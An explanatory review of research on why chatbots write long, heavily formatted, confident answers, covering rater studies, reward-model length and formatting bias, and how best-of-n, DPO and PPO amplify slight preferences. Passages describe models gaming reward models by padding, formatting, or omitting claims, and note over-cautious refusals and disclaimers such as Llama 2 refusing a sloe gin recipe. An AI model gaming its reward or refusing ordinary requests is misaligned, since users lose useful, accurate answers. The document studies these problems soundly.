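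$L$ is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 percentage points. $Q$ is the average of the two rates minus 50%, or 7.0 points. An excellent answer would thus beat an equally long weaker one 57% of the time, so making the lengths equal would remove about two thirds of its original advantage. That share is imprecise, and the data are consistent with values from about 44% to 94%.

The researchers acknowledge that not all of $L$ can be called length bias. The calculation assumes that the longer version of an answer is no better than the original, but a model that has to write 1,400 words instead of 600 may include more useful analysis. Oddly, in the original comparisons, the better answer won about as often when the gap in length was smallest (64.0%) as when it was largest (65.7%). The attorneys may have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was.

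In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) report an experiment on trust that kept the answer fixed and changed only the explanation that followed. In it, 179 people saw a model's answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and judged how likely each was to be correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a nine-word statement of the answer and how sure the model was.

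People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person was more confident in a random correct answer than in a random incorrect one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers' statistical test favored no real difference between the two.

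This is better evidence that length can create an impression of quality, because changing the explanation didn't change whether the answer was right. But longer explanations also give more reasons, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of length either. Steyvers and colleagues also measured confidence rather than preference, though someone comparing two chatbots might well choose the answer they feel surer about.

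### Rewriting one answer

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* includes a human baseline for its reward model results. The reward models chose structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1%. The researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, then told it to make each answer longer or more structured and change nothing else. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to be shorter or less structured. Because both answers in each pair had been rewritten, any side effects of rewriting were less likely to favor one of them.

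Three crowd workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. Excluding ties and three-way splits left 89 pairs for length and 95 for structure. People chose the longer version in 30 of the 89 pairs (33.7%). For structure, the paper describes their preference as equal to the reward models', or about 85 of the 95 pairs.

The result for length goes against the pattern in the Arena, in PRISM and among the attorneys, most likely because these rewrites were meant to add words without adding substance. The paper's example expands a plain sentence about how exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress into one that includes "muscular fortification through resistance training" and lower cortisol levels. The longer version is also stiffer and more technical, so people may have disliked the wording as much as the length. Even so, any preference these workers had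 for length was too weak to make up for such padding.

Of the tests with people, the comparison of structured and plainer answers comes closest to changing only the layout. It suggests a strong preference for structure, but the size of that preference is uncertain. Workers were told to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" and to justify each choice in writing, which may have made them notice layout more than usual. "More structured" could also mean numbering, headings or a clearer order, so the result can't be attributed to bullet points alone. The appendix also prints the instruction for removing flattery in place of the one for removing structure, presumably a copying mistake.

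Other evidence points to a smaller preference. The same researchers examined a sample of training data and found that when only one of two answers had structure, it won 65.5% of the time. They suggest that a feature stands out more when nothing else differs. The small test in *Judging the Judges* found no clear human preference for markdown over prose. *From Lists to Emojis*, however, reports that human evaluators strongly favor lists, links, bold text and emojis. It is therefore clearer that raters prefer structure than how strongly they prefer it.

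Only a test with identical text removes every difference in content. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes one, though it varied how the text arrived rather than its layout. The same stored answer won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Among the answers that appeared gradually, those that finished later had no advantage. Presentation can therefore affect votes substantially even when the wording is identical. A comparable test of layout would compare a text whose markdown is displayed as headers and lists with the same text displayed as ordinary paragraphs.

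### What length and lists do for a reader

Raters can have a good reason to prefer a structured answer to an unstructured one with the same content. Someone who wants the third step of a recipe can find it faster in a numbered list than in a paragraph, so the list is a better answer for that reader.

Completeness can be just as useful. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a small study of health chatbots, people scanned longer answers but said they valued the complete information. One version of the chatbot hid its answer behind a button with a short summary. All the participants preferred seeing the whole answer from the start, partly because some hadn't realized they could open it.

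The comments in PRISM also suggest that many people want more detail. Besides the requests for longer answers, Chen and colleagues found that 32% of participants praised detail and 12% praised brevity. They were explaining what they liked in their own words, so length wasn't just affecting their ratings without their noticing. But the answers they saw were only a few dozen words long, and were much more likely to leave something out than a current chatbot's answers are.

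Preference tests don't show whether people choose a list because it helps them or because it looks thorough. The rewriting experiment has this limitation, since it recorded only which answer people preferred. A better test would compare how well readers find a fact, follow instructions or recall the main points with each layout. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* warns that too many lists can make an answer feel formulaic or fail to convey an argument that would work better as prose.

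### Crowd workers and experts

Crowd workers often lack the knowledge to judge content. In the multiple-choice part of their study, Steyvers and colleagues also asked participants to answer the questions themselves after seeing the model's answer. Participants working with GPT-3.5 were right 51% of the time, and the model 52%. Across both models used in that part, when participants overruled the model, their answers were right 33% of the time and the model's 39%. The length and confidence of an explanation may be among the few things such people can assess.

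Experts can check more of an answer, but the attorneys' choices still shifted sharply when the weaker answer became the longer one. Legal work may be unusual because a missing clause or argument can be a serious fault, so experienced lawyers could reasonably treat length as a sign of care. No study has given attorneys and crowd workers the same pairs of answers with only the length changed, so it is unclear which group responds more strongly to length itself.

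Expertise probably helps raters most when an answer looks comprehensive but contains little. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, three of the researchers judged pairs of answers to questions about language-processing research themselves, because crowd workers might not know the subject. In one example, the first answer explains a few technical developments in some depth. The second has eight broad headings, from objectives to future directions, and ends with a summary. The researchers preferred the specific answer, but a reward model scored the broad one higher.

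Programmers showed a similar mix of judgment and susceptibility in an early study of ChatGPT. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions with answers people had written on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and judged 77% verbose. Those error rates are for an early model and are weak evidence about current ones.

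The 12 participants in the study's user test preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 35% of the time, citing their comprehensiveness and articulate style. They also overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. The ChatGPT and human answers differed in content, authorship and style, so the study can't isolate the effect of form. But participants chose the human answer most of the time, even though ChatGPT's was usually wordier and more polished.

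## Do raters reward hedges, disclaimers and closing summaries?

Raters tend to give lower scores to answers that contain refusals or disclaimers, and they choose answers with hedging words slightly less often than answers without them. Their preferences therefore don't explain chatbots' caution well. Developers' written rules explain it better, at least for disclaimers. Whether raters like closing summaries is unclear, because the main studies of style did not measure them.

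People call several habits "hedging", and raters may treat them differently. A chatbot can express doubt about a claim, as in "it's probably Nouakchott". It can remind the reader that it is only an AI, recommend seeing a doctor, or refuse to answer. It can also qualify a view by describing what other people think.

### Disclaimers, warnings and balance

Chen and colleagues also searched the answers in PRISM for three kinds of cautious wording. The table shows the change in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind, holding other features equal.

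| Wording | Examples | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and disclaimers | "as an AI", "I cannot provide" | −2.14 |
| Warnings | "be careful", "seek professional advice" | 0.05 |
| Other viewpoints | "some people argue", "on the other hand" | 0.65 |

Refusals and disclaimers had the most negative coefficient of all 12 features. This feature combines real refusals with phrases such as "as an AI language model", which can introduce a full answer, so the penalty may come mostly from the refusals. The penalty shrank to 0.81 points later in the conversations, when participants compared two replies from the same model.

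Participants who gave safety a higher priority penalized disclaimers slightly less, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

Warnings made almost no difference to ratings and didn't make answers seem safer. But the search for warnings also counted ordinary words such as "risk" and "safety", which an answer about road safety would contain even without a warning. The average effect could also be near zero because raters welcomed some warnings and were annoyed by others.

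Raters showed at most a weak preference for balance. Answers with phrases that introduced other viewpoints got slightly higher ratings, but not in the later comparisons. None of the three lists includes words such as "probably" or "maybe", so evidence on expressed uncertainty has to come from other studies.

### Do confident answers seem more accurate?

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to change the tone of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by five language models. They told the models to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain" in some answers and authoritative and persuasive in others.

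One group of crowd workers scored the answers for quality, and another group marked their errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of answers that each group marked as factually wrong:

| Instruction about tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
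| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported the most errors in the cautious answers, but Hosking and colleagues found the fewest there. The researchers think this is because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Raters who take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy will tend to prefer confident-sounding answers, even when they are wrong.

The cautious answers also received the lowest quality scores. Across all the answers, quality and perceived assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. But tone may not be the only reason for the low scores. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and in a related test a refusal lowered quality scores more than any of nine other faults. Some cautious answers were also less useful. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious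 instruction said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make regular gin.

### Words of uncertainty

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They searched four collections of preference data for expressions of uncertainty, such as "I think" or "maybe", and found them in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In pairwise comparisons, annotators preferred uncertain texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also preferred plain texts to those with expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", so they weren't simply rewarding bold claims.

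A reward model trained on these collections gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements of certainty 0.82 and statements of uncertainty −1.86. Under the formula that reward models use, the 5.89-point gap between plain and uncertain statements gives the plain one a more than 99% chance of being preferred. That is a much stronger preference than the annotators' own choices showed, but the test was artificial because its answers were fragments such as "I think it's", with no city after them.

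Annotators may have rejected some uncertain texts because those texts were wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a test of newer models, hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. A rater who judged only accuracy would reject hedged answers more often.

Readers can also take a hedge as a sign that an answer may need checking. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of a chatbot's answer. Participants relied on the chatbot nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain or confident, but chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when the opening expressed uncertainty. Someone who wants to use an answer right away has a reason to prefer one without a hedge.

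Well-placed hedges can still be useful. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment that added hedges only where the AI was wrong. People's acceptance of its wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct ones didn't change significantly. When the AI's own uncertainty estimates determined where the hedges went, none of the differences was significant. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites other experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty increased trust and satisfaction. Raters may therefore dislike hedges partly because chatbots put them in the wrong places.

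Chatbots rarely express this kind of doubt. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine models multiple-choice questions without asking how sure they were, only about 5% of the answers included any expression of certainty or uncertainty. The newer models in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged 11% of their correct answers and 25% of their wrong ones.

Preference training may be one reason chatbots express certainty more often than doubt. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, Zhou and colleagues found that models without RLHF expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while models with RLHF did the opposite. We would expect this if raters disliked expressions of doubt. The caution people notice in chatbots therefore probably consists more of disclaimers, warnings and balancing remarks than of expressions of doubt.

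### What developers ask for

Raters don't always follow their own tastes, because developers may tell them what to reward. Ouyang and colleagues instructed InstructGPT's contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. They suspected this was partly why the model hedged too much, as it did when asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin. If so, the reward model learned OpenAI's rule from the contractors' choices.

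In 2024, OpenAI published its rules in the first *Model Spec*, which was meant to guide the researchers and data labelers who create material for RLHF. OpenAI had not yet used the document in that form, but had based parts of it on documents already in use. Its default behaviors included "Express uncertainty" and "Assume an objective point of view".

A February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec also told models to provide information without giving "regulated advice", which includes legal and medical advice. According to a list in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, this rule had more authority than the one about uncertainty. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override it, but ordinary users can't. A user who wants a plain medical opinion may therefore be told to see a doctor, whatever raters think of that response.

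OpenAI's stated reasons for caution don't depend on raters liking it. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) recommends expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from mistakes such as a wrong medication dose. It also lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. OpenAI trains its models to follow the document but says they don't yet follow it fully. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

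Written rules can also reach a model through an AI judge. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reprints a prompt for rating an answer's honesty from 1 to 5. An entirely wrong answer gets 1 if it is confident and 2 if it is unconfident. An answer with serious mistakes gets 2 if it is confident and 3 if it is unconfident. Hedging a bad answer gains a point, provided the judge can tell that the answer is bad.

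At least one AI judge has favored hedged answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines preference data for models that work with images, in which OpenAI's GPT-4V rated the answers. The researchers compared answers whose word counts differed by at most 15% and found 1.48 times as many hedges in the preferred ones. The share of answers with any hedge differed less, at 60.6% of the preferred answers and 55.5% of the others. Words such as "suggests" and "likely" may be accurate when a model describes what a picture seems to show. Still, this preference is the opposite of the one Zhou and colleagues found, so training on an AI judge's choices could add hedges that human raters would not have rewarded.

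Safety training is a likely source of disclaimers and refusals. Hosking and colleagues asked two models for a sloe gin recipe, with no instruction about tone. Command, a Cohere model that had not gone through RLHF, gave one. Meta's Llama 2, which had gone through RLHF, did not, and warned that making the drink at home might be illegal and that some recipes might contain toxic ingredients. The researchers had also given Llama 2 a standing instruction to be safe and avoid harmful or illegal content. When they added an instruction to be assertive, it began a recipe but advised consulting a medical professional before drinking any alcohol. The two models differed in many ways, so we can't tell from this example how much of the caution came from training and how much from the standing instruction. But people who ask for a recipe are unlikely to prefer a refusal.

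Users have also complained about excessive caution. In its March 2026 release notes, OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reflected user feedback and reduced unnecessary "dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Some users evidently disliked overconfident wording too.

Rules explain disclaimers better than they explain hedges. OpenAI has told its models to express uncertainty since 2024, yet the models tested in *Wrong with Confidence* gave three quarters of their wrong answers without a hedge. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier research that similarly found models favored helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing doubt. An instruction to express uncertainty may have little effect if preference training discourages it. A proper test would train the same model with and without a given rule and count the hedges in each version's answers.

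### Do hedges survive because they come with longer answers?

Raters could dislike disclaimers and still choose many answers that contain them, if those answers were also longer or more balanced. In PRISM, the length coefficient was 5.56 and the penalty for disclaimers was 2.14, so about 0.38 standard deviations of extra length would offset one standard deviation more of disclaimers. The penalty for disclaimers was 1.18 points smaller on controversial topics than in conversations on subjects that participants chose freely. On controversial topics, raters could easily prefer a long answer that sets out both sides, even if it includes a reminder that an AI has no opinions.

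This is a plausible explanation for balancing remarks, which add length and which raters may slightly like regardless of length. It works less well for words of uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues did not adjust their counts for length, so the counts include any advantage hedges gained from appearing in longer answers, yet the rejected texts still contained more hedges. The cautious answers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment also tended to be shorter.

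A preference for length would preserve disclaimers only while the two were hard to separate. If the preference data include enough long answers without disclaimers, a reward model can learn to favor length and penalize disclaimers.

### The closing summary

Neither the Arena's style control nor Chen and colleagues' list of features includes a measure of closing summaries. A summary makes an answer longer but adds little or no content, so it may not earn the votes that longer answers usually get.

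Indirect evidence suggests that raters dislike repetition when they notice it. Crowd workers usually rejected the padded answers in the rewriting experiment, and Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until answers began to repeat themselves. But crowd workers often missed repetition. They marked it in 1.2% of the assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. A summary that rewords earlier points may be even harder to recognize as repetition, and it may make the answer seem complete to a busy rater.

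AI judges may be more easily impressed by summaries, as two early ones were by lists padded with rephrased items.

Researchers could test whether raters reward closing summaries by asking people to choose between answers that end with a summary and copies with the summary deleted. They should include both short and long answers, because a summary that is redundant after three paragraphs may help someone who has skimmed a much longer answer.

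## How does a slight preference in the data become a strong habit in the model?

Even if raters choose longer answers only slightly more often, a reward model trained on their choices may base much of its score on length. Training the chatbot then raises that score in whatever way is easiest, and adding words or bullet points is usually easier than giving a more accurate answer. Repeated training can make the chatbot's answers much longer than the ones raters chose. The same can happen with lists and bold text.

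### How slight the preference is

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers in several collections of preference data. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, preferred answers averaged 192 words, 20% more than the 160 for rejected ones. When GPT-4 judged answers for the AlpacaEval benchmark, preferred answers averaged 325 words and rejected ones 239.

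The length gap is much smaller in HH-RLHF, a collection of roughly 169,000 human choices published by Anthropic. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports averages of 956 characters for preferred texts and 940 for rejected ones, a difference of about three words. Its examples are whole conversations that differ only in the last reply. If the averages are also for whole conversations, the shared text makes the gap smaller as a percentage but doesn't change the 16-character difference.

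*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the longer answer won in three datasets. In WebGPT, where people chose between long answers to open questions, the longer one won 56% of the time. The figure was 60% in Stack, which pairs answers from a technical forum and treats the one with more upvotes as the winner. It was 63% in RLCD, where a language model wrote both replies in each pair, following instructions that made one better than the other.

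### Why a reward model relies on length

Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset. They then took sets of eight answers to the same prompt and compared the answers' lengths with their scores:

| Dataset | Longer answer won | Choices the reward model predicted | Correlation between length and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
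| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

WebGPT had the weakest preference for length but the strongest correlation between length and score, probably because the correlation also depends on what else the reward model has learned. The WebGPT reward model predicted fewer than two thirds of the choices, so it had probably learned little about what makes an answer good. Length could then account for most of the variation in its scores, even if each extra word raised the score only slightly.

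Length is easy to learn because it is the same feature in every subject, whereas learning to spot a factual error in an answer about chemistry doesn't help with spotting one in an answer about history. Nearly every pair of answers also differs in length, so nearly every pair provides some evidence about it. Lists and bold text appear in fewer pairs but are just as easy to recognize. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length by counting characters and bold text by counting double asterisks, but accuracy can't be measured with a count like these.

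To see how the habit forms, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the scores stayed close together, which means the model had barely learned to tell the answers apart. When it confidently predicted a winner, it usually picked the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs in which the shorter answer had won. They suggest that a small number of easy pairs, in which the longer answer won, had a disproportionate effect on training.

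Collecting more choices of the same kind would not necessarily help. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different reward functions can explain the same set of choices, however large the set. When better answers tend to be longer, a reward model that scores length and one that scores quality differ mainly on pairs where the shorter answer is better.

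### A worked example

Even a small weight on length can have a large effect once training starts to raise the score. Suppose that a reward model scores answers by the formula

$$r = q + 0.3\,\ell$$

Suppose an answer's score is $q + 0.3\ell$, where $q$ is its quality and $\ell$ is its length, both measured in standard deviations from the average of the model's answers to the same prompt. If quality and length are independent and each follows a bell curve, the variance of the score is $1 + 0.3^2 = 1.09$, and length contributes 0.09 of that, or about 8%. A rater who always chose the higher-scoring of two random answers would choose the longer one 59% of the time, about as often as the longer answer won in Stack.

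Now let the model write 16 answers to a prompt and keep only the one with the highest score, a method that researchers call best-of-n sampling. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The average length rises by that amount times the correlation between length and score:

$$\Delta \ell = 1.77 \times \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{1.09}} \approx 0.51$$

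Quality rises by 1.69 standard deviations, so the selection mostly does what the developer wants. But the average answer also becomes longer than 69% of the model's original answers.

The developer can then train the model to imitate the winning answers, have it write 16 new ones for each prompt, and select again. If the new answers vary as much as the old ones did, each round adds another 0.51 standard deviations to the average length. After four rounds, with the weight on length still at 0.3, the average answer is about two standard deviations longer than at the start, and longer than 98% of the original answers.

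This result depends on the model producing new, varied answers in each round. If it only reproduced the winners, two rounds would amount to picking the best of 256 original answers, and length would rise by about 0.8 instead of 1.0. The example also assumes that the score keeps rising at the same rate for answers longer than any the raters saw. Real raters would eventually tire of the extra text, but a reward model trained without examples of this may continue to reward it.

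The assumption that quality varies as much as length is probably too generous. A small model can't learn more chemistry by trying 16 times, but it can always write another paragraph. If quality varies only half as much, the gain in length per round becomes

$$\Delta \ell = 1.77 \times \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.3^2}} \approx 0.91$$

If all 16 answers are equally good, the longest wins, and length rises by 1.77 standard deviations. The harder it is to improve the content, the more the selection depends on length.

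Reinforcement learning has a similar effect without separate rounds of selection. The formula behind DPO implies that the best possible model multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the example, this raises average length by $0.3/\beta$ standard deviations and leaves the spread of lengths unchanged. With $\beta = 0.15$, answers become two standard deviations longer on average, about the same increase as four rounds of best-of-16 produce. Halving the penalty would double the increase.

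### Adding biased pairs on purpose

Zhang and colleagues tested how little data it takes to bias a reward model toward formatting. They started with UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-judged answers, and removed every pair in which an answer contained bold text or a list. They then added a small number of pairs whose answers differed only in formatting, and labeled the formatted answer as the winner. They tested the reward model on 200 more such pairs for each type of formatting. A model that ignored formatting would pick each version about half the time.

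Without the added pairs, the reward model picked the version with a list 51% of the time. That rose to 71.5% when list-favoring pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. Doubling the share to 1.4% added only two more points. For bold text, the figure rose from 57.5% to 61% when added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, which could be chance in a test of this size, and to 88% when they made up 0.7%.

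In each added pair, the winning answer was always the formatted one and differed from the other only in formatting. The researchers had also removed pairs that might have shown the opposite preference. In ordinary preference data, formatted answers sometimes lose, and the answers being compared differ in many other ways. The experiment therefore shows how readily a reward model learns to favor formatting when the data are consistent, but not how much bias ordinary preference data produce.

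Published reward models were often biased even without such interference. Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on six open models that predict preferences. Four picked the bold version at least 95% of the time. A fifth picked it 77.5% of the time, although its developers had trained it on data meant to reduce other biases. The sixth, trained on UltraFeedback, picked it only 37.5% of the time, so the direction of the bias can depend on the training data.

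### From the reward model to the chatbot

The researchers then used a reward model biased toward both lists and bold text to train a version of Llama 3 that at first used almost no bold. They compared three methods on the same 60,000 prompts. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote five answers to every prompt before training began, and the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest became the winner and loser. Online DPO split the prompts into three rounds, and the partly trained model wrote new answers for each round. In PPO, the reward model also scored new answers as training went on.

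| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Online DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

All three methods increased both kinds of formatting, and the two that used fresh answers increased bold text far more than the third did. After one round with 20,000 prompts, the online model used about as much formatting as the offline model did after all 60,000, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

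A better explanation is that DPO can teach a preference for bold text only through pairs in which one answer has bold text and the other doesn't. If bold appeared at random in 0.4% of the starting model's answers, only about 2% of prompts would have a bold answer among their five. Offline DPO never gets more bold answers to train on. In online DPO, the first round makes bold text more common, so the second round has more pairs that reward it. More than a quarter of the starting model's answers already had lists, which may be why offline DPO could increase lists almost as much as PPO did.

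Zhang and colleagues also report figures for two models that other teams trained from the same starting point. Those teams used reward models trained on larger collections of preference data, without the deliberately biased pairs. Bold text appeared in 41.5% of answers from the model trained with online DPO and 7.9% from the one trained with PPO. Lists appeared in 48.7% and 57.4%, respectively. Ordinary preference data can evidently produce as much formatting as deliberately biased data, although the amount varies a lot.

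Online DPO changed the layout of the model's answers much more than it improved their content. The model's scores on three math and coding tests moved by less than four percentage points. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10% to 33%, but GPT-4 judges the answers on that benchmark and is biased toward formatting.

A single round of selection had a milder effect. Zhang and colleagues tried best-of-n sampling with another version of Llama 3, which already formatted heavily, and scored the candidates with the reward model biased toward both bold text and lists. As they increased the number of candidates, the share of answers with bold text rose from 43% to 52%, and the share with lists rose from 57% to 64%.

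### Rewarding nothing but length

Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the benefit of preference training comes from length. They trained models from Meta's first Llama family with PPO, and answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To find out why reward scores also rose, they grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the score had improved within each group.

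On WebGPT, 98% of the total gain in reward came from writing longer answers, and only 2% came from improvement at equal length. The share from improvement at equal length was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the maximum length.

The researchers then removed the reward model altogether and replaced it with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

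The reward is highest when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens, a target set above the starting model's average length. The table shows how often each method's answers beat the starting model's, with the average length in tokens in parentheses. For comparison, the researchers also had the starting model write eight answers and kept the longest.

| Dataset | PPO with a reward model | PPO with the length formula | Longest of eight |
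|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

The length formula did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of choices. The judges were OpenAI models imitating human raters. These models may have a length bias of their own, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers did worse than shorter answers from the length formula.

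Singhal and colleagues suspect that rewarding length improved answers because the model was also penalized for drifting from the starting model. The starting model is unlikely to produce repetitive padding, so the penalty discourages it, and the model has to reach the target length by writing something more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD but hardly changed on Stack. If they are right, rewarding length can make answers somewhat better, and a developer who looks only at win rates may not notice that the reward model has learned little besides length.

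Longer answers after training are not always a fault. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls length bias a common symptom of preference training done badly, but he also gives an example of training done well. Starling Beta, a chatbot from March 2024, wrote longer answers after its preference training and rose ten places in the Arena. Lambert thinks the extra length was useful to voters.

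### Lists that no one seemed to prefer

A habit can also grow when the data show no preference for it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained a small Google model on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were in list form. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the model's answers were in list form.

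Equal shares mean that when only one of two answers was a list, the list won about as often as it lost. Raters could have had a slight preference too small to show in the rounded figures, or lists may have benefited from something else the reward model scored highly, such as looking thorough. Eisenstein and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which is that training leads the language model to write answers unlike any in the preference data. The reward model has to extrapolate to score those answers, and no rater has checked the scores.

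Researchers had hoped to catch errors in reward models by averaging five that had learned from the same choices but started from different random seeds. But three of the five, each used alone, led to about as many lists as the average did. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this result mathematically. Averaging removes errors the models make independently, but if they share a bias, training converges on that bias.

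The same study found clearer amplification in summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but training with the averaged reward doubled the length of the model's summaries. It also doubled the amount of text copied from the original post, although the preference for copying in the data was also slight.

Reinforcement learning can also shorten text. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded news summaries for being consistent with the article, the summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers. A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to contradict its source, so leaving things out was an easy way to raise the score.

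### Reward models since 2025

The reward models in these experiments are now old, and developers have since tried to remove the length bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent reward models and an older one on school math problems. They compared each wrong solution with two correct ones, one concise (about 170 words) and one wordy (about 480). A reward model without a length bias should pick the correct solution equally often whether it is concise or wordy.

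The older model usually picked the correct solution when it was wordy, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several of the newer models were instead more likely to pick a wrong solution when the correct one was wordy. Their developers seem to have overcorrected when they chose training data to avoid rewarding verbosity.

On general prompts, the link between length and score has become weak. Fein and colleagues took 64 answers to each prompt and found an average correlation of 0.10 across the five models, ignoring whether it was positive or negative. Singhal and colleagues had found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72, though with different prompts and models. At 0.10, picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers would change the average length by about 0.18 standard deviations, roughly a third of the shift in the worked example.

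A bias that is weak on average can still be strong where style and quality conflict. *BiasReducer* includes a test made of Arena votes in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer. Five open reward models matched the voters' choices in only 33% of these pairs on average, and the best of them in 51%, about the same as guessing. One of the lowest scores, 23%, came from a 2025 model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. Fein and colleagues had found that another model in that family penalized wordy math solutions. A reward model that penalizes long math solutions may therefore still favor long or formatted answers to other questions.

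The paper also shows how such a bias affects training. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO, with the reward model that had agreed with voters least often. Its answers grew from 274 to 331 words. An AI judge scored their quality about the same, at 4.29 out of 10 compared with 4.24 before, but found more verbosity. GRPO can lengthen answers by itself, but a second GRPO run with a less biased version of the reward model reached only 285 words. Most of the growth therefore came from the reward model. A small Llama model's answers grew less, from 301 to 318 words.

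These increases are far smaller than the doubling that Singhal and colleagues saw on WebGPT, but the starting models already wrote long answers. All of the reward models tested were open. Outsiders can't run the same tests on the reward models behind the leading commercial chatbots, because those aren't public.

Newer reward models are still biased against hedging. All five models that Fein and colleagues tested preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Expressed confidence is another easy feature to change, and Lamparth and colleagues found that penalizing length can shift training toward answers that sound more confident.

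## Which causes of length and formatting involve no rater preference?

Example answers and developers' rules can shape a chatbot's style without anyone comparing two answers. Training algorithms also affect length, but there is less evidence that they make chat answers long by themselves. DPO mostly amplifies a preference already in the data, and a flaw in GRPO mainly lengthens reasoning. Chatbots' answers also differ so much in length and layout that a preference shared by all raters can't fully explain them.

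### How DPO adds up tokens

The reward implied by DPO's formula depends on how much more probable an answer has become since training began. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm becomes a sum over all $T$ of them:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|x, y_{<t})}$$

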